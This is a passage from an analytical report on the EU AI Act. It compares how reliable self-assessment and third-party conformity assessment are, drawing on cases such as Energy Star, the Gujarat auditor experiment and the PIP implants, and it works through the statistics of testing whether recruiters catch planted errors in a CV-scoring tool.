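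A vague requirement is also easier to satisfy. If the courts decide that a visible override button and a page of instructions amount to effective oversight, most declarations of compliance will be true. Self-assessment would then be more reliable in the strict sense, but rejected applicants would be no better off.

Every copy of a given software version is the same, whereas the amount of plasticiser in a toy can vary between batches. The Lyon firm therefore avoids a common source of failure in factories, and a single test of its tool is more informative than a single test of a toy. This advantage lasts only until the next version. If the firm builds its tool on another company's AI model and that company changes the model, the firm is in the same position as a toy manufacturer whose supplier has switched materials. The tool's scores may shift, or the reasons shown under them may no longer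 match how it works, and nobody will notice unless someone is checking.

The camping cooker may be the closest parallel to human oversight. It passed the tests in the standard but failed because of how people used it. A future standard on oversight could easily have the same gap, for example if it covered the information on a recruiter's screen but not the number of applications the recruiter has to review. A provider could then follow the standard and be presumed compliant while the oversight failed at busy employers. The Act does require providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but a provider that has met the standard has less reason to look for misuse the standard doesn't cover.

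Inexperience will probably also make self-assessment less reliable, at least at first. If small firms still struggle with product rules that have existed for decades, many AI start-ups will misread a law they are applying for the first time.

Authorities should find it easier to draw a random sample of high-risk AI systems than of toys. The Court of Audit found that Dutch inspectors couldn't say how many products or sellers their market contained, which makes a random sample impossible. The AI Act's database will list the high-risk systems that providers have registered, so an authority could pick 100 of them at random. If 20 failed, the true failure rate among registered systems would probably be between 13% and 29%. The sample would miss unregistered systems, and inspectors would need a sound test of oversight. But nothing in the law prevents authorities from spending part of their budget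 on a random sample, and without one, the first failure rates for AI will have the same bias as the rates for toys.

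## Whether third-party assessment is more reliable

If an authority drew that random sample and 20 of the 100 self-assessed systems failed, advocates of outside assessment would argue that a notified body would have caught most of the 20. The testing industry has published figures that seem to support that argument.

In 2022, members of the TIC Council, an association of testing, inspection and certification companies, bought 120 electrical products in ordinary shops in seven EU countries. All carried the CE marking, and none showed any sign of third-party assessment. Nemko, a certification company, reports in *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) that 85 of them (71%) failed a laboratory's safety tests and that 28 (23%) had faults that could start a fire, destroy property or put somebody in hospital.

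The council's members would profit if more manufacturers had to use outside assessors, but the testing looks reasonable. The buyers took well-known and unknown brands from the shelves, and the laboratory had no ties to the council. Wennersten (2023), who works for the certification company Intertek, describes buying 20 battery chargers, heaters, toasters and irons from four shops in northern Stockholm. The failure rate is somewhat higher than the 54% that the British regulator found for best-selling mains appliances.

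Neither Nemko nor Wennersten describes a comparison group of certified products, so the 71% failure rate for self-assessed goods can't show how certified toasters would have done in the same laboratory. Gas appliances, which a notified body must assess, also failed in large numbers when EU authorities tested them.

The trend over time doesn't help either. The share of dangerous products rose from 17% in the council's previous survey to 23%, according to BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU*, a notice from a British association of testing laboratories. But with 120 products, the margin of error on the 23% is about eight percentage points either way, so the rise could be chance.

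Testing 120 certified products as well would have helped but not settled the matter. A manufacturer that pays for a certificate it doesn't legally need is probably more careful than one that doesn't, so its toasters might have been safer even without the certificate. Comparing products that must have an outside test with products that needn't is no better. In the United States, the consumer safety regulator CPSC's guide *General Use Products Certification and Testing* explains that an approved laboratory must test children's products, while manufacturers may test other goods in-house. But a doll and a table lamp differ in so many ways that comparing their failure rates would reveal little about the effect of who tested them.

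The better evidence comes from cases where the same kind of product went through one route and then the other.

### Energy Star before and after outside certification

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced it in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. Until the end of 2010, manufacturers of most products tested their own models, reported the results and received the label.

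*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily a fraudulent applicant could get the Energy Star label. GAO's investigators set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist. The programme approved 15 of them, rejected two, and hadn't answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

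One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. EPA officials told the investigators that probably nobody had read its description. A computer monitor got its label within 30 minutes. The picture of an "air cleaner" on one fake company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it.

Only four of the 20 applications called for outside verification. The investigators claimed that an industry testing institute had tested their ventilating fan, and officials rejected the fan after the institute told them it hadn't. A similar check stopped a light bulb. For the air cleaner, officials emailed the applicant to ask whether the product met an outside laboratory's ozone standard, and approved it when the applicant said it did. The fourth application, for a string of lights with test results from an invented laboratory, never got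 an answer. The requirement for an outside test therefore worked when officials contacted the tester, but not when they took the applicant's word.

Tests of real products, done four months earlier for the agency's internal watchdog, suggest that the label was not worthless. For the EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), evaluators bought two units each of 60 labelled models: 20 monitors, 20 printers and 20 pieces of audio equipment. A government laboratory tested all 120 units, and 118 met the standard. The two that failed were the same model of printer, which took too long to enter sleep mode.

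GAO tested what a dishonest company could get away with, while the inspector general measured how often real products failed to meet the standard. Shoppers mostly need to know the second. The inspector general's figure is inexact because the evaluators picked models that big retailers had in stock. Even in a random sample, one failure among 60 models would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. Still, EPA's *Integrity Report 2007* gives a similar figure from the agency's own tests under self-certification, which three of 172 models failed.

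From 1 January 2011, the EPA required outside certification of every Energy Star product, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). An independent certification body now reviews the test data before a product gets the label. A manufacturer can still test products in its own laboratory if the laboratory joins a scheme of witnessed or supervised testing, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. Certification bodies also take some models off the shelf every year and have them retested. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) gives the results for 2023, which can be roughly compared with those from the earlier period.

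| | Manufacturers certified their own products | Outside bodies certified them |
|---|---|---|
| All categories tested | 3 of 172 models failed, up to 2007 (2%) | 74 disqualified, 1,218 tested, 2023 (6%) |
| Monitors, printers and audio equipment, or the nearest later categories | 1 of 60 models failed, 2009 (2%) | 3 disqualified, 161 tested, 2023 (2%) |

In the categories the inspector general had tested, the failure rate was about the same 14 years later, and across the whole programme it was higher.

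This doesn't mean that outside certification made things worse. The agency has tightened many of its standards since 2009, and some of the models it disqualified in 2023 had failed a test the year before. It can also nominate up to half of the models that certification bodies test, according to the ENERGY STAR website, so the later sample probably over-represents suspect models. The figures also omit the fraud that GAO was worried about, and a bogus product such as a petrol-powered alarm clock would be harder to get certified today.

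Lighting accounted for 45 of ENERGY STAR's 74 disqualifications in 2023, although only 132 of the 1,218 models tested were lighting products. Without lighting, the disqualification rate drops to about 3%. All 45 lamps, light fittings and decorative strings had been through an outside certifier. ENERGY STAR responded by putting the companies behind the worst bulb factories under closer supervision.

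Some of the manufacturers that GAO interviewed in 2011 were considering labelling fewer products because of the cost of certification.

Self-certification worked so well for monitors partly because the standard was easy to meet. The inspector general also tested 30 units without the label, and 18 would have qualified for it. Competitors kept watch too. Officials told GAO that some manufacturers test each other's appliances, and complaints from rivals had led the government into a dispute with LG over how the company tested its refrigerators. Anyone can buy a refrigerator and plug it into a meter, but a competitor of the Lyon firm would find it much harder to show that recruiters can't oversee the CV tool, because it would need a licence, some recruiters and a way to tell good scores from bad ones.

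### How much a check can add

The Energy Star figures make more sense with a little arithmetic. Let *c* be the share of systems that comply before anyone checks them, and let *s* be the share of non-compliant systems that the check stops. If every compliant system passes, then

reliability = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)).

The numerator is the share of systems that comply and pass. The denominator adds the ones that don't comply but pass anyway.

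Suppose 60 of 100 CV tools allow effective oversight and 40 don't. If a check stops 5% of the noncompliant tools, it catches 2, and 60 of the remaining 98 declared systems comply, so reliability is 61%. If it stops 20% of the noncompliant tools, it catches 8, and reliability is 60 out of 92, or 65%. If it stops 70%, it catches 28, and reliability rises to 60 out of 72, or 83%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. But trying different values shows when a stricter check is worth having.

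| Share that comply before the check | Check stops 5% of the rest | Stops 20% | Stops 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 60% | 61% | 65% | 83% |
| 30% | 31% | 35% | 59% |

Monitors were in the top row, where nearly every product complies. There, a much better check raises reliability by only about three percentage points, which a test of 60 models would be unlikely to detect. In the bottom row, the same improvement nearly doubles reliability, but about four in ten declarations are still false even with the strict check.

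The formula does not depend on who does the checking. An outside assessor therefore improves reliability only by stopping more bad systems than the provider would, which requires a test that detects the fault. A notified body that only reads the provider's file might stop the same 5% of bad systems as the provider, and reliability would then be 61% either way.

Two of the assumptions are too simple. First, real checks also reject some compliant tools. If the strict check wrongly failed 10% of them, reliability would fall only from 83% to 82%, but six firms would be unable to sell sound products. Second, a provider that fails a check will often fix the product rather than give up. If the 28 tools that the strict check caught all came back repaired, 88 of the 100 tools on the market would comply. Self-assessment can do well here because the provider can repair a fault the day it finds it.

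### What outside assessors found in defence cybersecurity

Self-assessments and third-party assessments of US Department of Defense contractors can give very different results. These contractors must put a long list of security controls in place to protect sensitive information, and for years most of them scored themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points, subtracts points for every missing control, and enters the result in a government database. The lowest possible score is −203.

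In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, according to the US Department of Justice. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that the company had implemented only 22% of the controls. Of the 313 points it could lose, MORSECORP had reported losing 6, while the consultant found it had lost 252.

Some controls may have lapsed in the eighteen months between the two scores, but that can hardly explain a gap of 246 points. The company also admitted that it hadn't fully implemented the controls, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. The controls are a fairly concrete list, unlike Article 14, so an error this large suggests that self-assessment against a term like "effective" would also be unreliable.

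On the other hand, MORSECORP chose and paid the consultant itself, as JD Supra also reports, and still received a very unfavorable report. The contract did not reward a favorable one, and the company wanted to know its weaknesses. A consultant has more reason to be lenient when the report decides whether the client can sell anything.

The government learned of the problem from a whistleblower, who sued in January 2023 while the score of 104 was still in the database, according to his lawyers at the Whistleblower Law Collaborative. MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first such settlement over a contractor's failure to correct its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one. So the customer learns nothing from an accurate outside assessment if only the assessed company sees it.

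One case can't show how often contractors exaggerate, and this one is public because it went so badly. But the department had already lost enough confidence in self-reported scores to design a certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) lists the programme's requirements among the conditions for paying MORSECORP. Under a timetable adopted in 2025, contractors with less sensitive information continue to assess themselves, while many others need a certificate from an accredited assessor, generally from November 2026. The contractor chooses and pays that assessor too. It is too early to compare the two groups, and comparing them will be difficult because the department requires outside assessment for the more sensitive work.

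### When the outside assessor misses the fault

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. The implants carried the CE marking, and the notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women worldwide.

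TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It announced every visit in advance, and it never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. The records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The court ruled that the medical device rules of the time did not require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test devices unless they had evidence that a device might not comply.

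For this fault, those eight visits had an *s* close to zero. They might have caught a badly run factory, but a manufacturer that showed its visitors one set of materials and used another on other days could pass every time. Ten more such visits would probably have made no difference. The EU has since rewritten its medical device law to require unannounced audits with tests on samples. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits but doesn't expressly require unannounced ones.

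A weak check can attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman checked websites that displayed an outside organisation's seal of approval against independent data on which sites were unsafe, for example because they sent spam or spread malicious software. Sites with the seal of TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

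Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe checked very little, while its seal helped most the sites that visitors had reason to distrust. Suppose 95% of all sites are sound, but only 88% of those that apply for a seal. If the certifier stops 5% of the bad applicants, about 89% of the sites with a seal will be sound, so a visitor would do better to avoid sites that have one. A seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter competing programme, was some evidence that a site was sound.

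The AI Act mostly avoids this selection problem because it requires all high-risk providers to have an assessment. But it lets some biometric providers choose between self-assessment and a notified body. Careful firms might choose a notified body because they expect to pass, while firms whose compliance is doubtful might choose one because they need the body's identification number next to the CE marking. If authorities later publish separate failure rates for the two groups, the difference will partly reflect which firms chose each route.

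### The Gujarat experiment

All the evidence so far is observational. The best evidence on outside assessors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections weren't working. An auditor visits each of the most polluting plants three times a year, measures the pollution in its air emissions and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

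The system had strong safeguards on paper. Every audit team needed four members with technical degrees, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

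The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The regulator helped to design the new system, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from an organisation that funds evaluations, notes that it also took part in the study team. For the plants under the new rules, four things changed:

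- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen, but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

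Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the actual chimney emissions.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in the narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% of the engineers' readings fell. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose one slightly below the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

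Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant across all pollutants. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant the researchers had assigned it to than at one under the old rules.

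The published results are detailed enough to put into the formula, if one assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really within the limit | 56% | about 61% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Share of bad readings that auditors reported as bad (*s*) | 35% | 86% |
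| Reliability of a reading reported as compliant | 66% | 92% |

The outside auditors' reports in the first column had some value. They were right about two times in three, but a reader who simply assumed that every plant complied would have been right 56% of the time. The auditors had the same training and instruments in both columns. Most of the difference between the columns came from what the auditors stood to gain or lose by telling the truth.

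The plants also responded by cutting their average pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed in the final survey. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which left plants slightly above it with less to fear from an honest auditor.

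This experiment is good evidence that companies shouldn't choose and pay their own auditors, though people often cite it as proof. The four changes were introduced together, and Duflo and colleagues are clear that they can't separate the effects experimentally. Some weaker evidence suggests that rechecking and accuracy-based pay mattered in their own right. Reported pollution jumped exactly when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Under the old rules, when plants still chose and paid their auditors, auditors reported more accurately after the engineers had rechecked one of their plants.

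The researchers also argue that each part depends on the others. If auditors were paid more but their work was never rechecked, they could go on inventing numbers. If their work was rechecked but they were not assigned to clients, a reputation for leniency would still bring them business.

A notified body under the AI Act resembles an auditor under Gujarat's old rules more than one under the new ones.

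| Change in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for a notified body |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The provider normally chooses. The Commission assigns the body only for systems that its AI Office supervises |
| A fixed fee from a central fund | The provider pays, even when the Commission assigns the body |
| Unannounced rechecks of 20% of readings | Authorities supervise notified bodies, but the Act sets no share of assessments to repeat |
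| Pay that depends on accuracy | None, though an authority can restrict or withdraw a designation |

European certifiers may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, because they have well-known names to protect and charge enough to do the work. Gujarat was an extreme case, where an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other sectors or countries. But Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their licences, and that threat achieved little until somebody started repeating their measurements.

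Rechecking is probably the cheapest of the four changes to copy, and it would work for self-assessment too. An authority could repeat the oversight tests on a random fifth of declared CV tools, whoever did the original assessment, and providers would know that their tools might be retested.

An authority would need a measurement it could repeat, though. In Gujarat the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, so a large gap between two readings meant that someone had probably cheated. But suppose a notified body shows 20 recruiters one bad score each, and 12 of them catch it. An authority repeats the test with 20 other recruiters, and 8 catch it. The difference between 60% and 40% could easily be due to chance, so the authority couldn't tell whether the notified body had been lenient or just lucky.

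## What a test of human oversight before sale can show

A bigger test with agreed rules would make it easier to tell whether a result reflects leniency or luck. If a standard fixed how many recruiters take part, what kind of bad scores they see and how many they must catch, the Lyon firm, a notified body and an authority could all run the same experiment and compare results. The European standards bodies now have a draft on human oversight, but it probably won't settle all of these rules.

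### What the draft standard covers

The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management systems, and were still working on the rest.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 used to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but the standards bodies have since split it up. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* now covers only logging. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, lists a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight from March 2026. By August, Part 3 covered only human oversight. Germany's standards institute published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

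The contents list from DIN gives a fair idea of the draft. The draft has clauses on risk scenarios, on how quickly somebody must react, and on "overload and conflict", which seems to cover the problem of the recruiter with 600 applications. It distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It also has separate requirements for the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. Most of these headings name a process, a software function or a document, all of which an assessor can check without watching anybody work.

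One heading, "Testing for automation bias", comes closer to a test of people. The whole clause fits on one page, along with the clause on awareness of the bias and the start of the one on interpreting outputs, so it can't be more than a few paragraphs long. That is enough room for a pass mark, but hardly for rules on how many people take part, how hard the errors are to spot and how to analyse the results.

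The heading doesn't show whether the draft sets a pass mark. A single figure seems unlikely, because the same catch rate would have to suit CV tools, credit scoring and border control. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British Standards Institution's page on the draft, describes it as "not specific to any particular sector". The provider probably chooses its own test and threshold and documents both.

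The draft standard on human oversight may still change. The draft on quality management failed its public enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The final version came out about nine months later. If the oversight draft also fails its enquiry and follows the same schedule, it would become a standard around July 2027, five months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

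If the draft passes, its weaknesses could remain until the second edition. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard with a positive enquiry can skip the final vote and that comments will wait for the next version, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. If it applies to the oversight draft, a psychologist's comment that the automation-bias test is too weak would have to wait for the second edition, while providers relied on the first. How much outsiders can see of the process is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November for more transparency.

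### A Spanish guide with planted errors

The Commission doesn't appear to have issued guidance specific to Article 14. An international guide, ISO/IEC 42105, was still a draft when DIN's *Information technology* (2025) invited comments on it until February 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which grew out of a pilot scheme with companies.

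AESIA recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on in a test environment to see whether its staff notice. In one of the agency's examples, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would keep the mode out of live use because a deliberate error there could cause a real one. It also wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person did, so that anyone with access to the records can work out how often staff overrule it.

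Using forced errors tests the reviewers themselves, which is a better idea than anything in Annex VI. But AESIA doesn't specify how many errors to use or set a pass mark. Of the 32 documents it lists as helpful for building a compliance file, the only one on forced errors is a set of manuals describing the function, and none covers the test results. A provider could build the function, describe it properly and complete the file without anyone finding out whether reviewers catch the errors.

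### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe the choice behind these drafts in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a short position paper that reports no experiment but is unusually direct about what testing would involve. They expect assessments to fall between a simple checklist and an experiment with users.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an assessor can tick, such as whether the provider or employer has told overseers about their tendency to trust the system too much, whether overseers have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Either the product manager in Lyon or a notified body could complete such a list in an afternoon.

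These items mostly restate the law, so an assessor can tick the first one after showing recruiters a slide about automation bias, regardless of what the recruiters do afterwards. Adding detail helps only up to a point, because the list could go on indefinitely. Langer and colleagues mention the skills an overseer needs and the maximum length of a shift, and one could add the size of the screen.

In an experiment, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and correct the decisions that need correcting. Researchers can also compare designs, such as a page with three reasons under each score and one without. The results are evidence about whether oversight is effective, as Article 14(1) requires.

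Testing human oversight also takes a lot of work. A firm would need someone trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to design the study and interpret the results. It would also have to decide whether to repeat the study after each update or change of staff. One study often doesn't settle a question about design, so Langer and colleagues suggest that requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, since a driver overseeing an autonomous car has to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter may need practice in ethical reasoning.

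Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment when the checklist result isn't clear enough. This seems sensible, but it would probably never lead to an experiment for the CV tool. The button and the training slides exist and the three reasons are on the screen, so the checklist result would be clear. It would be better to base the decision on risk, so that a tool that ranks thousands of applicants needs an experiment however well it does on the checklist.

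They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a provider can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best one. Providers can address this by writing down the test and the pass mark before seeing any results. The Act already requires this on the strict reading of Article 9.

### What assessors have tried so far

Published attempts at assessment are much closer to the checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements with methods for verifying them. It divides these methods into controls, which are safeguards such as procedures and documentation, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. It lists seven methods for human oversight and classes them all as controls.

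| Method | What the assessor confirms | What this examines |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override | An operator can take control at any time | A feature |
| Supervisory control | Operators are able to supervise the system and step in | Possibly people, if the assessor watches them |
| Strategic governance | The organisation has defined and documented its oversight | Papers |
| Informed consent | Users get clear information and can refuse | A feature and its wording |
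| User preferences | The system adapts to users' settings | A feature |
| Opt-in and opt-out | Users can switch AI functions on or off | A feature |
| Audit trails | Tamper-evident logs record actions and decisions | A feature and its records |

The last column is a judgement about what each check would involve in practice. Only supervisory control could become a test of people, and an assessor could also satisfy it by reading a job description. None of the seven methods deals with automation bias. Consent, preferences and opting out come from the broader idea of human agency in the EU's earlier ethics guidelines, which Buscemi and colleagues used to organise their list. These three aren't among the five abilities in Article 14.

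For technical robustness, by contrast, five of the seven methods are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks. Engineers have tried to break software for decades and know how to write down the procedure. Buscemi and colleagues don't present their list as complete, so leaving out user tests doesn't mean they oppose them. But a provider that worked through the list would hardly test its oversight measures, even though it would test its software thoroughly.

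In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took the emotion recognition model behind RIOT through a self-assessment. RIOT is an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. The researchers used a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

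They rebuilt the model from its documentation and started with its known faults. The original data didn't contain enough information on race and age to check fairness, so they switched to datasets that did. They then ran technical tests, found further weaknesses in the documentation, testing procedures and consistency of the model's performance, and repaired them. The improved model was more accurate and met the criteria they had examined. This is good evidence that a provider who checks its own system can fix it immediately.

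But the researchers had examined only two of the six dimensions, reliability and fairness, both of which they had judged to be medium risks. They ran out of time for others with the same rating, including autonomy and control, the dimension closest to human oversight. They had no product to sell and no customers waiting. A busy firm might well make the same choice, since accuracy and fairness can be measured with datasets, while a study of oversight requires recruiting participants.

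The trial also wasn't a rehearsal for the legal procedure, and Autischer and colleagues are clear that the catalogue can't replace harmonised standards.

The work closest to the Lyon firm's situation is *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (November 2026), for which Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of requirements with guiding questions, for recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The questions should help a provider collect evidence and think critically about its design.

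Good questions could improve the oversight chapter considerably, for example by leading the product manager to ask what a recruiter sees when the tool misreads a CV. But answering questions about oversight does not measure it, and Punzi and colleagues leave empirical and quantitative evaluation to future work.

Their more troubling finding is that the provider of the recruitment tool, which is responsible for compliance, may not be able to get the technical details it needs from the company that developed the model. If the Lyon firm doesn't know why the model gives one applicant 72 and another 58, the three reasons under each score may be little more than plausible text. Punzi and colleagues expect the employer to lack this information too, so it may struggle to oversee the system. A test with recruiters would partly avoid this problem, because it measures whether they catch bad scores without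 requiring anyone to explain how the model produced them.

### Planting errors in the CV tool

Suppose the Lyon firm wants to know whether recruiters catch at least 80% of bad scores, a target it set itself. The firm collects applications that experienced recruiters have already assessed, changes some of the tool's scores so that they are clearly wrong, and mixes them with correct ones. A recruiter catches a bad score by overriding or flagging it.

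The result depends heavily on which errors the firm plants. If the tool misreads "2014–2024" as 2014 alone, it loses ten years of experience, and any recruiter who opens the CV will see the mistake. But if it takes 13 points off for parental leave, the resulting score of 61 instead of 74 looks reasonable. A test full of misread dates would therefore make the tool look better than it is. Planting single errors may not work at all for testing discrimination, because the unfairness may show only across hundreds of scores. Someone would also have to define unfairness, and Langer and colleagues point out that the various definitions of fairness can't all hold at once.

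The firm must also count false alarms, because a recruiter who overrides every score catches every error. If 10 of 200 applications have bad scores, one recruiter might catch 9 of them and wrongly override 5 of the 190 good scores, while another catches 9 and wrongly overrides 95. Both catch more than 80% of the bad scores, but the second also overrides half of the good ones, and some applicants will lose an interview as a result.

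Now suppose recruiters catch 9 of 10 planted errors. That looks like a comfortable pass, but with ten errors chance plays a large part. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. For 9 out of 10 the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The true catch rate could easily be 65%. If recruiters catch 90 of 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%, which lies entirely above the target. (Both use Wilson's formula, which works better than the textbook one for small samples.)

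If the true rate is only 70% and the firm counts 8 or more out of 10 as a pass, the tool would pass 38% of the time. With 100 errors and a pass mark of 80, it would pass less than 2% of the time.

Small tests are even weaker evidence if the firm can repeat them. A provider that runs three tests of ten errors each, on a tool with a true rate of 70%, has a 76% chance of at least one pass. Under self-assessment, it could include only the passing test in its file, and nobody outside the firm would know about the others. The firm needn't be dishonest to do this. It might decide that the first group of recruiters was tired, improve the instructions slightly and try again. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, who tend not to find such audits credible. Filing a test plan with a third party before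 testing begins would deal with much of this problem, whoever runs the test.

A small test is much better at exposing a bad tool than at approving a good one. If ten recruiters see one planted error each and only three catch it, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 11% to 60%. A firm with a target above 60% can then be fairly sure that it has missed it, after perhaps a day's work. Even a small provider therefore has little excuse for not testing.

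### Why ten recruiters aren't a hundred

The interval of 83% to 94% assumes that the 100 judgements are independent. They would be if 100 recruiters each saw one planted error, but a firm is more likely to show ten errors to each of ten recruiters.

But one recruiter may open every CV while another only glances at the score. Once the firm has watched the second recruiter miss four errors, it learns little from a fifth miss, and nothing about how the next recruiter would do. In the extreme case, nine recruiters catch every error and one catches none. The total is still 90 out of 100, but the firm has learned only that nine people out of ten are careful, so the interval is again 60% to 98%.

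Real cases lie in between. If each recruiter judges *m* planted errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements by the same person, then *n* judgements are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 100 judgements are worth about 36. The value of 0.2 is only an assumption, and the firm would have to estimate the real one from its own results. In each row below, recruiters catch 90 of 100 errors.

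| Who made the 100 judgements | Worth about | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recruiters, 1 error each | 100 independent judgements | 83–94% |
| 20 recruiters, 5 errors each | 56 | 79–95% |
| 10 recruiters, 10 errors each | 36 | 76–96% |
| 5 recruiters, 20 errors each | 21 | 70–97% |

Only the first row has its whole interval above 80%. The same problem applies to the errors. If every recruiter sees the same ten errors and they happen to be easy to spot, testing more recruiters won't correct for that. The firm needs a varied set of errors as well as a varied group of people.

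On these assumptions, the firm would need to test 18 recruiters with ten planted errors each, and they would have to catch 90% of them, before it could say with reasonable confidence that recruiters catch more than 80% of errors. Planted errors should also be fairly rare, or the recruiters will start to suspect every score. If one application in 20 has a planted error, each recruiter has to review 200 applications. At three minutes per application, that takes ten hours each, or 180 hours in total. At €40 an hour, the recruiters' time alone costs €7,200, slightly more than the Commission's adjusted estimate for all of a provider's compliance work on one system.

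Comparing two designs requires an even larger study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%, the firm would need about 290 independent judgements for each version of the page. With ten errors per recruiter and the same correlation, that means about 80 recruiters per version. No small provider will do this for every new feature. A trade association or the Commission could pay for such studies once and publish them, in line with Langer and colleagues' suggestion that requirements draw on pooled research.

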